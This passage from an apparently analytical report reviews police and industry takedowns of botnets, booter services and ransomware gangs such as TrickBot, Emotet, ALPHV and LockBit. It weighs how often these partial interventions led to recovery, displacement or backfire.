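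The eight surviving servers, and whatever the operators added later, were enough for TrickBot to start infecting new computers again within weeks. In February 2021 the security company Check Point ranked it as the most widespread malware in the world. The immediate aim of the two actions was to protect the election from ransomware, and no major attack disrupted it, though nobody can show that one would have happened otherwise. As an attempt to remove TrickBot, the actions had failed by the following spring.

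#### Emotet's removal and return

In January 2021, police and prosecutors from the Netherlands, Germany, France, Lithuania, Ukraine, Britain, Canada and the United States acted against Emotet. Investigators took over several hundred servers from the inside, and Ukrainian police arrested two suspected operators. By an American estimate, Emotet had infected more than 1.6 million computers in the previous nine months.

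This operation went further than the TrickBot actions because it also dealt with the infected computers. Police redirected these computers to police-controlled servers and sent them an update that removed Emotet on 25 April 2021. An operator who later regained a command server would have had no infected computers to control.

Emotet was gone for almost ten months until, in mid-November 2021, researchers saw TrickBot downloading a new version of it onto computers that TrickBot already controlled. Emotet's operators could use those computers to start sending spam again, so they did not have to rebuild from nothing. By March 2022, researchers at the telecommunications company Lumen had counted about 130,000 computers in the new botnet, which is 8% of the earlier estimate, although the two figures cover different periods and used different methods.

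The police had cleared Emotet almost completely, but its ally TrickBot survived and helped it return. Cutwail seems to have done the same for GameOver Zeus on a smaller scale. When two networks can reinstall each other, a takedown's coverage is better measured across both, because reaching all of Emotet and none of TrickBot leaves a large part of the joint system in place.

TrickBot had survived, but some of Emotet's operators were also still free and had the software, so they could perhaps have paid another network to distribute it. The alliance with TrickBot probably made Emotet's return quicker and cheaper, but may not have been essential.

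Neither TrickBot nor Emotet ended up stronger. TrickBot's operators shut it down in February 2022, after many of its developers had moved to the Conti ransomware gang and to newer tools. Emotet never regained its former size, and its spam campaigns had largely stopped by mid-2023.

### How much takedowns miss

Nadji and colleagues tried to measure how much of a botnet's infrastructure past operations had left untouched. They studied three of Microsoft's court actions: one against the spam botnet Kelihos in September 2011, one against a group of Zeus botnets in March 2012, and one in September 2012 against 3322.org, a Chinese domain whose subdomains served the Nitol botnet.

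Their program, *rza*, started with the domain names in the court papers. It used historical records to find the servers those names had led to in the previous week, then found every other name that had led to the same servers. This works because domain names cost less than servers, so operators tend to put many names on one machine. The program then picked out the names that known malware had contacted and those that a separate scoring system rated as probably malicious.

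To compare the groups, the researchers counted how often computers looked up each name, as a rough stand-in for the number of victims. They then divided the median daily lookups for the names *rza* had found by the median for the names in the takedown. A ratio well above 1 suggests that the defenders missed something.

| Takedown | Names contacted by known malware | Names rated probably malicious | All names on the same servers |
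|---|---|---|---|
| Kelihos, 2011 | 0.9 | 5.7 | 10.2 |
| Zeus, 2012 | 0.6 | 2.2 | 8.1 |
| 3322.org, 2012 | 13.8 | 19.0 | 655 |

The ratios for Kelihos use the names in the court order, and the others use the names that Microsoft sent to its sinkholes. The right-hand column is best read as an upper limit, because innocent websites often share a server with malicious ones. In the Zeus case, there was other evidence of malicious use for only about 3% of those names.

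By the strictest test, the Kelihos and Zeus operations had found most of the malicious domains known at the time, while the 3322.org operation had missed many. Microsoft took over the service that directed traffic for all of 3322.org and sent the domains it had identified to sinkholes. The rest kept working, now on Microsoft's more reliable equipment. Many of these were probably malicious, so the takedown may have improved service for some of the criminals it missed. The study did not test whether those operators gained victims as a result.

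Kelihos shows that a takedown can score highly and still have little long-term effect. Its software included a peer-to-peer backup, and new variants soon appeared. Dark Reading's *Botnet Takedowns Spur Debate Over Effectiveness, Ethics* (2013) reports that defenders poisoned the second variant in March 2012 and that a strikingly similar network replaced it in less than a day. Rossow and colleagues found a third variant still active later that year.

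Nadji and colleagues used *rza* on 45 botnets that were active in April 2013 and concluded that defenders could probably disable 42 of them through domain names alone. They ran the malware while making its usual servers seem unreachable. Twenty-five botnets had no backup, and 17 had a fixed list of spare domains, which defenders could seize along with the main ones. Only the other three calculated new domain names or used a peer-to-peer network.

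That forecast covers only the existing botnet, not what its operators build next. It also describes botnets whose operators had not yet needed a better design. If defenders had taken down all 42, the three left would have been the hardest to attack, and the other operators would have had a reason to copy them.

### What happened after police seized booters

Researchers at Cambridge and several other universities have measured police action against booters, websites that sell floods of junk traffic, in more detail than anyone has managed for botnets. For *Booting the Booters* (2019), Collier, Thomas and colleagues ran decoy servers that attackers mistook for machines they could use to amplify their traffic, and the decoys recorded the victims. The team modelled the weekly number of attacks from June 2016 to April 2019 and looked for periods when it fell well below the expected level.

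They found five, all of which coincided with court cases, arrests or closures. The table lists the three closures, plus the two waves of seizures that Vu and colleagues studied later.

| Action | Fall in attacks | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Hack Forums closes its booter section, October 2016 | 30% | 13 weeks |
| Police close Webstresser, the largest booter, April 2018 | 21% | 3 weeks |
| FBI seizes 15 booter domains, December 2018 | 32% | 10 weeks |
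| FBI seizes 49 booter domains, December 2022 | 20–40% | about 6 weeks at most |
| FBI seizes 13 booter domains, May 2023 | No clear fall | – |

Closing one large booter had a smaller and briefer effect than closing many at once or shutting the marketplace where customers found them. Searching for falls in attacks and then matching them to events could credit the police with a decline that had another cause, but the pattern across countries makes that less likely. After the Webstresser takedown, for example, attacks fell significantly in the United States, France, Germany and Poland, but not in Russia, where booter operators had less reason to fear extradition.

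The Webstresser case also contains the clearest sign of retaliation. Attacks on targets in the Netherlands rose by 146% and stayed high for about four weeks. Collier and colleagues attribute this to reprisals against the Dutch police, who had led the operation. Attacks worldwide still fell, so most other countries benefited.

The December 2018 seizures closed two of the three largest booters. The market eventually recovered, and the third ended up with about 60% of it. Collier and colleagues point out that this concentration made the market more vulnerable, since a later action against that one site could do much more damage.

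A separate study of the same seizures, described in APNIC's *DDoS hide and seek* (2020), was less encouraging. One booter moved to a domain registered in advance, which within three days was among the million most visited in the world. The machines that amplified the attacks also stayed online, so the researchers saw no improvement for victims. Collier and colleagues suggest that the other team found a smaller effect because it used data only from October to January and did not account for seasonal changes.

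#### Which sites came back

Vu and colleagues found that 25 of the 48 booters hit in December 2022 returned, half of them within 19 hours. The other 23 stayed closed. Two of their operators openly gave up, advertising their code for sale or looking for freelance work, and the rest left quietly.

The estimated fall in attacks depends heavily on the dataset. The fitted models give falls of 39% and 43% in two sets of decoy-server records, 16% in network operators' reports of the kind of attack booters usually sell, and 13% in the booters' own published counts. The decoy records may overstate the fall because booters do not use every decoy all the time, but all four datasets show a real, brief fall.

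In May 2023, by contrast, all 11 booters came back. Nine of them had already been through the first wave, so selection probably explains much of the difference. The first wave had driven out operators with little commitment, and most of the operators hit by the second had already chosen to rebuild once.

The operators hit a second time had also had practice. After the first wave, booters that returned on newly registered domains typically took eight hours to get the site running once they had registered the name. After the second wave, the nine that police had hit twice typically took one hour. The share of seized domains with American registrars fell from 88% to 69%, which may mean that operators were moving out of the FBI's reach. The samples are too small for a reliable statistical test of either change.

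The seizures hurt particular booter businesses more than the trade as a whole. Attacks recovered even though the rebuilt sites drew far fewer visitors than the old ones. New, small booters made up much of the difference in the self-reported data, and some customers may have switched to other kinds of attack.

### Operation Endgame and Lumma

European and American police seem to have learned from Emotet's return. Operation Endgame, which Europol announced in May 2024, targeted several delivery services in the same week, including IcedID, SmokeLoader, Pikabot, Bumblebee and what remained of TrickBot. Criminals who lost one service would therefore find some of the obvious substitutes closed too. Police took down more than 100 servers, seized over 2,000 domains and arrested four people.

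The police have treated Endgame as a continuing campaign. In May 2025 they took down about 300 servers and 650 domains and issued warrants for 20 people. In November 2025 they disabled more than 1,000 servers, most of which supported a password-stealing program called Rhadamanthys and two other services.

Some of the targets have returned. Bumblebee was spreading again within five months of the first round, and DanaBot, a target in May 2025, reappeared with new servers six months later, in November. That absence was much longer than a booter's 19 hours, but these returns show that disrupting many services at once does not remove the people who write the malware.

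Lumma, a program that steals passwords, browser data and cryptocurrency wallets, is a useful comparison because its developers rented it to many customers, each of whom ran separate campaigns. Microsoft found it on more than 394,000 Windows computers in two months, and in May 2025 used a court order to seize or block about 2,300 domains. The US Justice Department seized the sites where customers logged in, then seized three replacements a day after the developers announced them.

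The interruption was short. Attacks were back near their usual level in June and July, according to the security company Trend Micro. Other criminals did Lumma more damage that autumn. Somebody, possibly a competitor, published personal details of people said to run it, and its Telegram accounts were stolen. Many customers moved to rival programs such as Vidar and StealC, and Lumma's activity dropped sharply.

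In February 2026 the security company Bitdefender reported that Lumma was again infecting computers on a large scale, with the help of a newer delivery program called CastleLoader. As with Emotet, a partner that the takedown had not reached helped restore the damaged service.

Lumma's history also shows that seizures alone are a poor measure of a takedown's success. Its developers could replace 2,300 domains within weeks, but found it harder to win back customers who no longer trusted them.

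### The case for repeated disruption

Most defenders accept that botnets and booters return after takedowns. APNIC's *Global DDoS-for-hire takedown* (2023), written by people who worked on the 2022 booter case, compares disruption to cutting several heads off a hydra. It concedes the operation had less impact than its organisers had hoped, but argues that takedowns give temporary relief and deter some operators and users.

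The relief can be substantial. In one set of decoy-server records, weekly attacks fell from about 45,000 to 25,000 after the December 2022 seizures. Over the full six weeks, a drop of that size would mean about 120,000 fewer attacks, though the usual Christmas dip probably explains part of the drop.

Timing can increase this benefit. Booter attacks tend to rise during school holidays, so even a few weeks of disruption is more useful then. Microsoft and Cyber Command applied similar reasoning when they disrupted TrickBot before the 2020 election.

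Defenders also hope to wear the operators down. In *Taking Down Booters*, published on Light Blue Touchpaper, Cambridge researchers describe a fight that neither side wins decisively, in which the aim is to keep the market from ever feeling stable. They would consider it a success if booters changed from cheap entertainment for teenagers into niche services for committed criminals. That change would be selection in the sense used in this report, and whether it is a success depends on what the committed criminals then do. For booters it probably is, because most of the harm comes from large numbers of unskilled customers.

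Measures aimed at those customers may be more cost-effective than seizures. From December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency bought search advertisements warning people who looked for booters that using them was illegal. The campaign cost a few thousand pounds. While it ran, attacks stopped growing in Britain but kept rising in the United States. Growth in Britain resumed within a few months of the campaign's end. In 2022 the agency also set up fake booters that warned anyone who registered. These drew about 7,000 visits in two months and few after that.

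Police have since combined the two approaches on a larger scale. In April 2026 they seized 53 domains and emailed 75,000 people to ask them to stop launching attacks, according to press headlines listed by the security company Aviatrix.

The strongest evidence against the argument that repeated seizures wear operators down is the May 2023 wave, which came less than five months after the first and had no measurable effect. By then an experienced booter operator needed about an hour to set up a new site, while investigators still had to gather evidence and obtain court orders for each seizure. Repeated seizures work only if each round takes away customers, staff or confidence that the operators cannot replace as quickly as a domain name.

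## The ALPHV ransomware gang after the FBI operation

The ransomware gang ALPHV, also called BlackCat, rebuilt after the FBI seized its websites in December 2023, as botnet operators often do after a takedown. But it also told its partners that they could now attack hospitals. Nine weeks later, one of those partners disabled a company that handles payments for much of American health care. US agencies judged that the gang's message had probably led to more attacks on the health sector, but the evidence is weaker than it first appears.

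### Ransomware as a service

Ransomware gangs encrypt victims' files and charge for the key. Many also copy the data first and threaten to publish it on a "leak site", so even a victim with good backups has a reason to pay.

ALPHV ran its ransomware as a service. A core group wrote the software and maintained the servers and the leak site, while outside criminals called affiliates chose the victims and broke into their networks. Affiliates generally kept 60–80% of each ransom, according to Krebs on Security (2023). Paganini (2026), in *Two U.S. cybersecurity professionals plead guilty in BlackCat/Alphv ransomware case*, describes three affiliates who extorted about $1.2 million from one victim and gave the core group 20%. An equal split of the rest would give each affiliate about $320,000.

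Affiliates who stop trusting a gang can take their skills to another. The gang's core group therefore depends on its reputation among criminals as well as on its servers, which it can replace.

By December 2023 ALPHV had attacked more than 1,000 victims and was the second most prolific ransomware service in the world, according to the Justice Department. Computer Weekly's *The LockBit takedown one year on* (2025) cites an estimate that LockBit, the largest, accounted for 25% of the victims named on leak sites in 2023 and ALPHV for 12%.

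### The FBI operation and the gang's reply

SecurityWeek reported that the FBI infiltrated ALPHV for several months with the help of informants. In early December the gang's leak site went offline for about five days, which the gang blamed on faulty equipment. On 19 December an FBI seizure notice appeared on the site. The Justice Department announced no arrests, but said agents had seized several of the gang's websites and were offering more than 500 victims a free tool to unlock their files.

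The gang soon took the site back. The site ran on Tor, a network that hides where a website is hosted, and whoever holds a Tor address's private key controls the address. The FBI and the gang both had the key, so whichever had published the site most recently controlled it.

While it had control, the gang posted new rules. Affiliates could now attack hospitals, nuclear power plants or anything else outside Russia and its neighbours in the Commonwealth of Independent States. They would also keep 90% of each ransom. The gang added that another 3,000 victims would not get their decryption keys because of the FBI's action, but the Justice Department had counted only about a third that many victims in total.

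The new 90% commission suggests the gang was worried about losing affiliates. An affiliate who had been keeping 80% would earn an eighth more from the same ransom, while the core group's share would halve.

### The attack on Change Healthcare

Change Healthcare, part of UnitedHealth Group, passes claims and payments between American insurers, pharmacies, doctors and hospitals. UnitedHealth's chief executive described the attack on it to the US Senate in *Testimony of Andrew Witty* (Witty, 2024). On 12 February 2024, criminals used stolen login details to enter a remote-access portal that lacked multi-factor authentication. They moved through the network, copied data and deployed ALPHV's ransomware on 21 February.

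The company disconnected its data centres to contain the attack. The shutdown disrupted prescriptions across the country for weeks, and some rural practices struggled to pay their staff. By late April UnitedHealth had advanced more than $6.5 billion to health-care providers in early payments and interest-free loans.

Witty decided to pay the ransom and confirmed to the Senate that it was $22 million in bitcoin, CBS News reported. The money reached an address linked to ALPHV on 1 March, according to Krebs on Security (2024). Two days later, an affiliate calling himself "Notchy" complained on a criminal forum that the gang had kept all of it. At the promised rate, his share would have been $19.8 million. He also said he still had the stolen data, which UnitedHealth had apparently paid to have destroyed.

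On 5 March the gang said it was closing and blamed "the feds". Its website again displayed an FBI seizure notice, but several researchers concluded that the notice was a copy of the December one. They believed the core group was running an "exit scam", in which the operators of a criminal service close it and keep their partners' money.

The breach affected about 192.7 million people, according to the HIPAA Journal, which is more than half the US population.

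### Did the operation cause attacks on hospitals?

On 27 February 2024, before the gang closed, the FBI, CISA and HHS updated *#StopRansomware* (2023), their public warning about it. ALPHV had named nearly 70 victims on its leak site since mid-December, and health care was the most common sector among them. The agencies wrote that the focus on health care was "likely in response" to the administrator's post encouraging affiliates to attack hospitals.

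That is a reasonable inference, since the gang had publicly announced the change and given its reason. But the agencies did not say how many of the victims were in health care, or what the share had been before December. If 70 victims were spread over ten sectors, a sector could top the list with only eight.

Health care may also have been a common target before the operation. The Justice Department listed health facilities among ALPHV's victims when it announced the operation, and CyberPeace Institute's *Ransomware Follow the Threat Actor* (2025) found that health care was the most targeted sector in its wider data. But ThreatDown's *ALPHV is singling out healthcare sector, say FBI and CISA* said that although ransomware gangs had long broken their promises to spare health care, ALPHV's particular focus on it was relatively new.

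The mix of affiliates probably changed too. If the more cautious affiliates left after the FBI operation, those who stayed would have been more willing, on average, to attack hospitals even without the post. That would still be a result of the operation, but through selection rather than retaliation. Leak sites mainly list victims who have not paid, so health-care victims would appear more often if they became less willing to pay, even if attacks on them had not increased.

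It is also unclear how much the old ban had restrained anyone. After a LockBit affiliate attacked a children's hospital in December 2022, LockBit apologised and said it had expelled the attacker. Investigators later found that the affiliate had stayed and built 127 more attacks, according to the National Crime Agency's *LockBit leader unmasked and sanctioned* (2024). ALPHV may have enforced its own ban just as loosely. The post probably did lead to some additional attacks on health care, but the published evidence cannot show how many.

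#### Would Change Healthcare have escaped?

The link between the FBI operation and the attack on Change Healthcare is even weaker. Change processes payments rather than running hospitals, so the gang's old rules against attacking hospitals might not have protected it. It was also a lucrative target with a poorly protected portal, and somebody had stolen a working login. An affiliate of almost any gang could have broken in and would have had a strong reason to.

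However, the gang had explicitly invited attacks on critical infrastructure, and the 90% commission may have persuaded Notchy to keep working with it. It seems fairly likely that Change would have been attacked even if the FBI had done nothing, but the attack might have come later or done less damage.

The operation is more plausibly to blame for ALPHV's decision to keep the ransom instead of paying its affiliate. Dark Reading described the gang's business as on shaky footing after the December seizure. A gang that expects years of further income has good reason to pay a successful affiliate, because other affiliates would hear if it did not. ALPHV had less future income to protect. Keeping the money left the data of millions of patients with an angry affiliate who could demand a second payment.

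### What the operation gained

By the day of the announcement, the FBI had helped dozens of victims use the tool, sparing them ransom demands of about $68 million. The total has since risen to about $99 million, according to the Justice Department's *Florida Ransomware Negotiator Who Extorted and Attacked Multiple U.S. Victims*. These figures may overstate the money saved, since victims often negotiate a lower ransom or refuse to pay. But they leave out the value of reopening a school or business sooner.

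Whether this $99 million gain outweighs the harm depends on how much the operation contributed to the attack on Change. If that attack cost the public $2 billion, an invented figure, the operation would have cancelled out its gain by raising the chance of the attack by five percentage points. This comparison leaves out any attacks that ALPHV would have carried out after March 2024 if it had survived.

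The operation does not count as a backfire under the definition used here. ALPHV still attacked many new victims in January and February, according to CPO Magazine, but it disappeared 11 weeks after the FBI's announcement. If the agencies are right about the hospitals, the gang was already losing when it attacked them in retaliation.

After ALPHV closed, many of its affiliates moved to other ransomware services, according to Intel 471's *Assessing the Disruptions of Ransomware Gangs*. Effects on one gang should therefore be assessed separately from effects on ransomware as a whole, as Smeets, MacColl and colleagues propose in *Assessing the Impact of Ransomware Interventions and Countermeasures*.

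### The operation against LockBit

On 20 February 2024, the day before hackers deployed the ransomware at Change Healthcare, Britain's National Crime Agency, the FBI and their partners acted against the LockBit gang in Operation Cronos. After infiltrating the gang for months, they seized 34 servers and its leak site, and police arrested two affiliates.

Investigators then used the seized systems to undermine LockBit's reputation. When affiliates logged in, they saw a message from the police that addressed them by user name, according to TechRadar's *LockBit registered nearly 200 "affiliates" over the past two years*. Investigators also used LockBit's leak site to expose affiliates and to publish evidence that the gang had failed to delete stolen data after victims paid, which gave later victims less reason to pay. In May they named the gang's leader as Dmitry Khoroshev, a Russian who had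 offered $10 million to anyone who could identify him. Britain, the United States and Australia imposed sanctions on him, and Sophos' *Operation Cronos continues* describes another round of arrests and sanctions that autumn.

LockBit opened a new site within days and threatened to publish data stolen from Fulton County, Georgia, if the county did not pay by 29 February. That day, it deleted the county's entry from the site. Experts told Krebs on Security that the gang was probably bluffing because the police had taken the data.

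By May 2024 the number of active LockBit affiliates had fallen from 194 to 69, and the gang's monthly attacks in Britain were down by 73%, according to the National Crime Agency. The agency was assessing its own operation, but *Inside LockBit* (2025) also cites an estimate by the analysis firm Chainalysis that the gang's revenue fell by almost 80%.

In May 2025 somebody broke into the system that LockBit's affiliates used and published its database, which covered about four months from December 2024. Gray, Manatova and colleagues, in *From Lamborghinis to Ladas*, checked the records against bitcoin transactions. Of 118 victims, 18 paid a total of $2.46 million, or roughly $0.6 million a month. One payment made up 86% of the total, and the other 17 averaged about $20,000. Before the takedown, LockBit had extorted more than $500 million in about four years (SC Media, *Operation Cronos dismantled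 LockBit ransomware group by undermining affiliate trust*, 2026), or around $10 million a month. LockBit's administrator said the leak exposed only a minor part of the business, so the real decline may have been smaller.

Gray and colleagues also report that the share of attacks ending in payment fell from 54% to 11.5%, but those figures are not comparable. The 54% comes from police data showing that 80 of the 148 affiliates who built attacks received a ransom at some point. A fairer comparison is the share of all registered affiliates who were ever paid, which fell from 41% to 13%. Even this exaggerates the decline, because the earlier affiliates had about two years to get paid and the later ones had four months.

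LockBit was still active in 2026. RansomLook's *Lockbit5*, a tracker page for the gang's latest version, had recorded 336 posts by 22 August. IntelFusions' *LockBit leads a four-fold jump in Dutch leak-site listings* (2026) reports that the gang claimed 26 and 33 victims in two consecutive weeks of June, but only four to ten a week from early August. The data that Gray and colleagues used list almost 1,900 victims over roughly two years before the takedown, or about 18 a week.

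LockBit's recent claims are unverified, and in 2024 it had padded its site with old victims. SC Media's *US Bank investigates LockBit ransomware claims of data breach* (2026) reports that when LockBit claimed in August 2026 to have breached US Bank, the bank said it had no sign that anyone had entered its network. LockBit has recovered part of its activity, but there is no evidence that it has regained its former income or standing.

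No other gang had taken over LockBit's share of the ransomware market by June 2025. A National Crime Agency officer quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *#Infosec2025* (2025) described a market split among many smaller groups, which might be more agile. The officer also linked police operations to a fall in ransom payments.

### What made retaliation possible

ALPHV could retaliate because the FBI had taken its websites and many of its keys but left its people free. The core group set up new servers, and its affiliates still had the skills and stolen logins they needed to enter networks. LockBit's deletion of the Fulton County entry suggests how much these remaining resources matter, since LockBit had apparently lost the data and could not carry out its threat.

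The gang could also escalate by dropping its rule against attacking hospitals. However weakly enforced, the rule had probably served the gang's own interests by avoiding the attention that such attacks bring. Lifting it took one message and had no immediate downside. LockBit had less room to escalate this way because its affiliates had already attacked more than 100 hospitals and health-care companies before the takedown.

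After the raid, ALPHV also had little to gain from restraint, because the FBI was already pursuing it and affiliates had reason to doubt that it could protect them. But LockBit's leader kept trying to rebuild his business after losing his anonymity and much of his reputation, so a damaged reputation does not always lead a gang to cheat its partners and close. ALPHV's core group may simply have left because $22 million was enough.

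## What the cases share and where they differ

The FBI and its partners acted against ALPHV and LockBit nine weeks apart. Both times they seized websites and decryption keys, but the gang's leaders stayed free. ALPHV began allowing attacks on hospitals and then shut down, while LockBit continued with much less income. The table compares these two cases with ten others. Its coverage figures are rough, and what they count varies with the records available for each case.

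| Case | What the defender hit | Estimated coverage | What survived | Adaptation | Recovery time | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green crabs, 2009–2014 | Adults | Over 90% of the population | Juveniles | None | About a year | Backfire by 2014, later reversed |
| Cocaine interdiction | Shipments | Up to about 25% of shipments | Traffickers, suppliers | New routes, smaller loads | No lasting interruption | Displacement |
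| US boat strikes, from 2025 | Boats | Unknown | Traffickers, suppliers | Aircraft, coastal routes | A short pause | Displacement |
| Mexican cartel leaders, from 2006 | Leaders | 20 of the 37 most wanted by 2011 | Local cells, rivals | Successors, splinter groups | Varied | Public harm |
| Russian oil price cap | Western shipping services | 33% of seaborne oil by October 2026 | Ships outside the cap | Shadow fleet, Russian flag and insurance | Gradual | Displacement, at a cost to Russia |
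| Garantex, 2025 | Servers, domains, $26 million | Most servers, little of the money | Staff, customers | Successor exchange | About ten days | Recovery |
| GameOver Zeus, 2014 | Peer network, proxies, backup domains | Every known control route | Operators, Cutwail | Simpler version | Six weeks, far smaller | Lasting success against the botnet |
| TrickBot, 2020 | Servers | 94% of identified servers | Operators, eight servers | New servers | Weeks | Recovery |
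| Emotet, 2021 | Servers, infected computers | Nearly all | Some operators, TrickBot | Return through TrickBot | Ten months, smaller | Partial recovery |
| Booters, December 2022 | 48 sites | Half of all sites | Two major booters | New domains | About six weeks | Recovery |
| ALPHV, 2023 | Websites, decryption keys | Keys for about half of known victims | Core group, affiliates | Fewer limits on targets | Days | Public harm, then closure |
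| LockBit, 2024 | Servers, reputation, two affiliates | Most sites, but not the store of leaked data | Leader, many affiliates | New sites, fewer US victims | Five days for the site, over two years for the business | Lasting damage |

Only the crab trapping is a clear backfire in the strict sense, and crabs are not an adaptive adversary. The nearest human case is the rise of the CJNG after Coronel's death, but nobody has compared it with what would have happened without the intervention. If harm to the public also counted as backfire, the removal of Mexican cartel leaders would qualify, and perhaps the ALPHV operation would too. Several partial actions helped. The 2014 operation broke GameOver Zeus, and the price cap probably cost Russia money for several years.

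Partial interventions rarely backfire, partly because most of what follows them can only return the adversary to where it would have been anyway. New servers replace old ones, and a surviving dealer takes over customers who were already buying. To end up ahead, the survivors need a lasting advantage they lacked before. In the lagoon, that advantage was the absence of adults that had been eating the young. Human adversaries might gain one if a strong competitor disappears or if they learn something they otherwise wouldn't have, but they usually have losses to make up first.

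A wider sample of ransomware operations shows a similar pattern. In *What To Do Against Ransomware?*, Meurs, Hoheisel and colleagues (2024) compared 29 interventions with the records of 12,250 victims named on the leak sites of 134 gangs. The interventions ranged from arrests and sanctions to the release of free decryption tools. In 12 cases, the gang had stopped or changed its name before the authorities acted. In the other 17, the gang carried on in eight cases, stopped in seven and changed its name in two.

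The raw victim counts for Clop, one gang in that sample, exaggerate any backfire after police arrested six alleged members in June 2021. Clop named 66 victims before the arrests and 464 afterwards, but the researchers' regular records began only in December 2020, so the first figure covers about six months and the second covers 33. The monthly average rose from roughly 11 victims to 14. Clop's totals also jump whenever it exploits a flaw in widely used software. One such campaign added about 390 victims in early 2025, according to Check Point Research's *The State of Ransomware* (2026).

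### What separates bad outcomes from good ones

Six features of the adversary or the operation help explain these results. Twelve cases are few enough to fit almost any pattern, so each feature needs testing against a case that goes the other way.

Adversaries recovered fastest when the survivors could rebuild on their own. Garantex's staff, TrickBot's operators and many booter owners kept their skills and needed only new servers or domain names. LockBit was a partial exception, because its leak site returned quickly but the gang listed fewer new victims. Pa Pa, Sekine and colleagues (2025), in *A Longitudinal Analysis of LockBit 3.0's Extortion Lifecycle*, checked the site every six hours for most of 532 days and found it online again five days after the takedown. By August 2024 it had 20 mirror addresses, up from nine before the takedown. The number of new victims listed fell sharply after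 police announced four arrests on 1 October.

Whether survivors can still get what they need from other people seems to matter more than whether they can rebuild alone. LockBit could replace its servers, but it also needed affiliates to work with it and victims to fear it. Before the takedown, many of the victims who appear to have paid did so more than ten days before the deadline. Afterwards, almost all the victims who appear to have paid waited until the last five days. Pa Pa and colleagues had no comparison group, so some affiliates may have left for unrelated reasons. Emotet was the opposite case, since its operators had lost almost all their infected computers and an ally supplied new ones.

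Outside demand explains why a market often recovers even when the targeted organisation does not. Booter attacks returned to their old level although the reopened sites had lost most of their visitors. Vu and colleagues found that about a quarter of the internet addresses that visited the seized sites tried more than one of them, which means many customers already knew of alternatives. The prospect of payment also attracts newcomers to ransomware. Gangs named 2,122 victims on leak sites in the first quarter of 2026, more than twice as many as in the same quarter of 2024, when police acted against LockBit. According to Help Net Security's *Ransomware in 2026* (2026), the security company Black Kite found that new gangs added victims without displacing established gangs. Check Point Research reports that payment rates have fallen to record lows, so the gangs' income has probably grown much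 less than their victim counts.

Partial action does not always fail when demand persists, though. When police concentrate on a few areas, the motives for crime remain, but *Spatial displacement and diffusion benefits*, a review combining the results of 16 studies, found that crime was more likely to fall nearby than to move there.

An adversary can also learn from an operation how the defender works. Garantex began changing its wallets daily after the United States sanctioned it, and Zeus moved to a peer-to-peer design after defenders had blocked its servers for years. *Marked for Disruption* (2021), a study of malware delivery networks, warns that operators who survive an incomplete takedown may rebuild in a form that is harder to attack. It also found that takedowns that included a seizure were the most effective in the long term, so this danger is not a general argument against takedowns.

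The police who attacked LockBit deliberately revealed their access. They took over its leak site, as Trend Micro's *Unveiling the Fallout* describes, and exposed its affiliates. Affiliates could not undo that exposure by changing servers, and they had to wonder what else the police knew. A police officer interviewed by Meurs and colleagues expected this uncertainty to deter criminals. Disclosure therefore hurts the defender most when it reveals a method that the adversary can block and the defender wanted to use again.

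An adversary's restraint affects the public more than it affects the adversary's strength. ALPHV could immediately drop its rule against attacking hospitals, and the FBI, CISA and HHS thought its announcement of the change had probably led to attacks on health care. The CJNG presumably also held back before its leader's death, but its nationwide retaliation lasted only a day. It still had a profitable business to protect, while ALPHV's was already in trouble, so an adversary may be more likely to abandon restraint when it expects little future income.

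LockBit retaliated on a smaller scale, using data it had already stolen. Before the takedown it had put prices on the data of 83 victims, and 77 of them did not reappear on the new site. The other six reappeared without a price, so the gang had probably released their data for free. The operation may have spared most of these victims further extortion while leaving a few worse off.

Several adversaries recovered through fallback routes that the defenders had missed. In 2013 the operators of GameOver Zeus regained their botnet through a layer of control that the defenders had overlooked, and in 2014 they lost it when the team attacked every layer at once. Combined measures also had a higher success rate in the 17 ransomware interventions. The gang stopped in three of the five cases that combined several measures, such as a takedown and arrests, and in four of the twelve that used a single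 measure. This difference could easily be due to chance.

Some fallbacks are also invisible until the adversary needs them. *DDoS Hide & Seek* (2019) traced the booter that returned within three days of the FBI's December 2018 seizures to a domain registered in June and left unused. But an operation can succeed without removing any fallbacks. The National Crime Agency's search advertisements left every booter running, yet kept the number of British attacks flat for about six months by discouraging customers.

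Continued pressure brought the crabs back under control after 2014, and LockBit's sharpest decline came more than seven months after its takedown, following new arrests. But the second wave of booter seizures had no measurable effect. Police seized only domain names in that wave, whereas the follow-up against LockBit included arrests and revealed its leader's identity. Meurs and colleagues recommend frequent small interventions over a single large one, but they did not compare gangs that police hit often with those hit once, so their data do not show whether that approach works better.

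### Which operations leave a record

The evidence overrepresents operations that failed, which makes partial interventions look worse than they are. Researchers can analyse the new software of a botnet that returns, and reporters can write about it, but they have little to study after the first week when a botnet disappears for good. Some successes leave no trace, as when a trafficker hears about an arrest and quits.

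Publicity can also make interventions look more effective. Police announce their successes and may keep quiet about a server they seized to no effect. Meurs and colleagues found their interventions mainly by searching the web for each gang's name, and they warn of a "searchlight effect", in which researchers find cases only where they look. According to Computer Weekly's *Dutch police disrupt half of ransomware operations*, Meurs spent four years embedded with Dutch police cyber teams. This gave him rare access but little distance from the police. If he and his colleagues had counted every gang that was inactive after an intervention as a success, the 12 late interventions would have inflated the result.

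Police choose their targets, which makes comparison even harder. Gangs with more victims, especially more large companies, were more likely to face an intervention. Such a gang may be better able to recover than an average one. It may also be at its peak, in which case its activity would probably have fallen without an intervention. These biases work in opposite directions, and nobody knows which is larger.

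A study's conclusions can depend on when its data end. Meurs and colleagues' data stop on 4 March 2024, so they count ALPHV among the gangs that carried on, although it announced its closure the next day. They also list 1,574 victims for LockBit before the takedown and 19 after it, but the second figure covers only two weeks. LockBit's weekly victim count initially fell by about half, from about 18 to nearly 10. Across all the gangs that carried on, the change in victim numbers was not statistically significant.

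LockBit's record changes again when measured at later dates. The gang claimed 163 victims in the first quarter of 2026, the fourth-highest total of any gang. That is about 54 a month, compared with nearly 80 before the takedown. It claimed only 14 in July and 18 in August, according to CYFIRMA's *Tracking Ransomware* (2026). Americans made up 21% of its victims in the first quarter, down from more than half. LockBit may have moved its attacks away from the countries that pursue it hardest, though Check Point Research notes that new affiliates from other regions could also explain the shift.

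In most of these cases, nobody knows what the adversary would have done if left alone. The main exceptions are the crabs, where researchers had untouched bays for comparison, and the booters, where they had two years of weekly attack counts. Two well-measured cases are too few to show how often interventions backfire, and backfire may be rare in the table partly because it is hard to prove.

### Coverage, speed and follow-up

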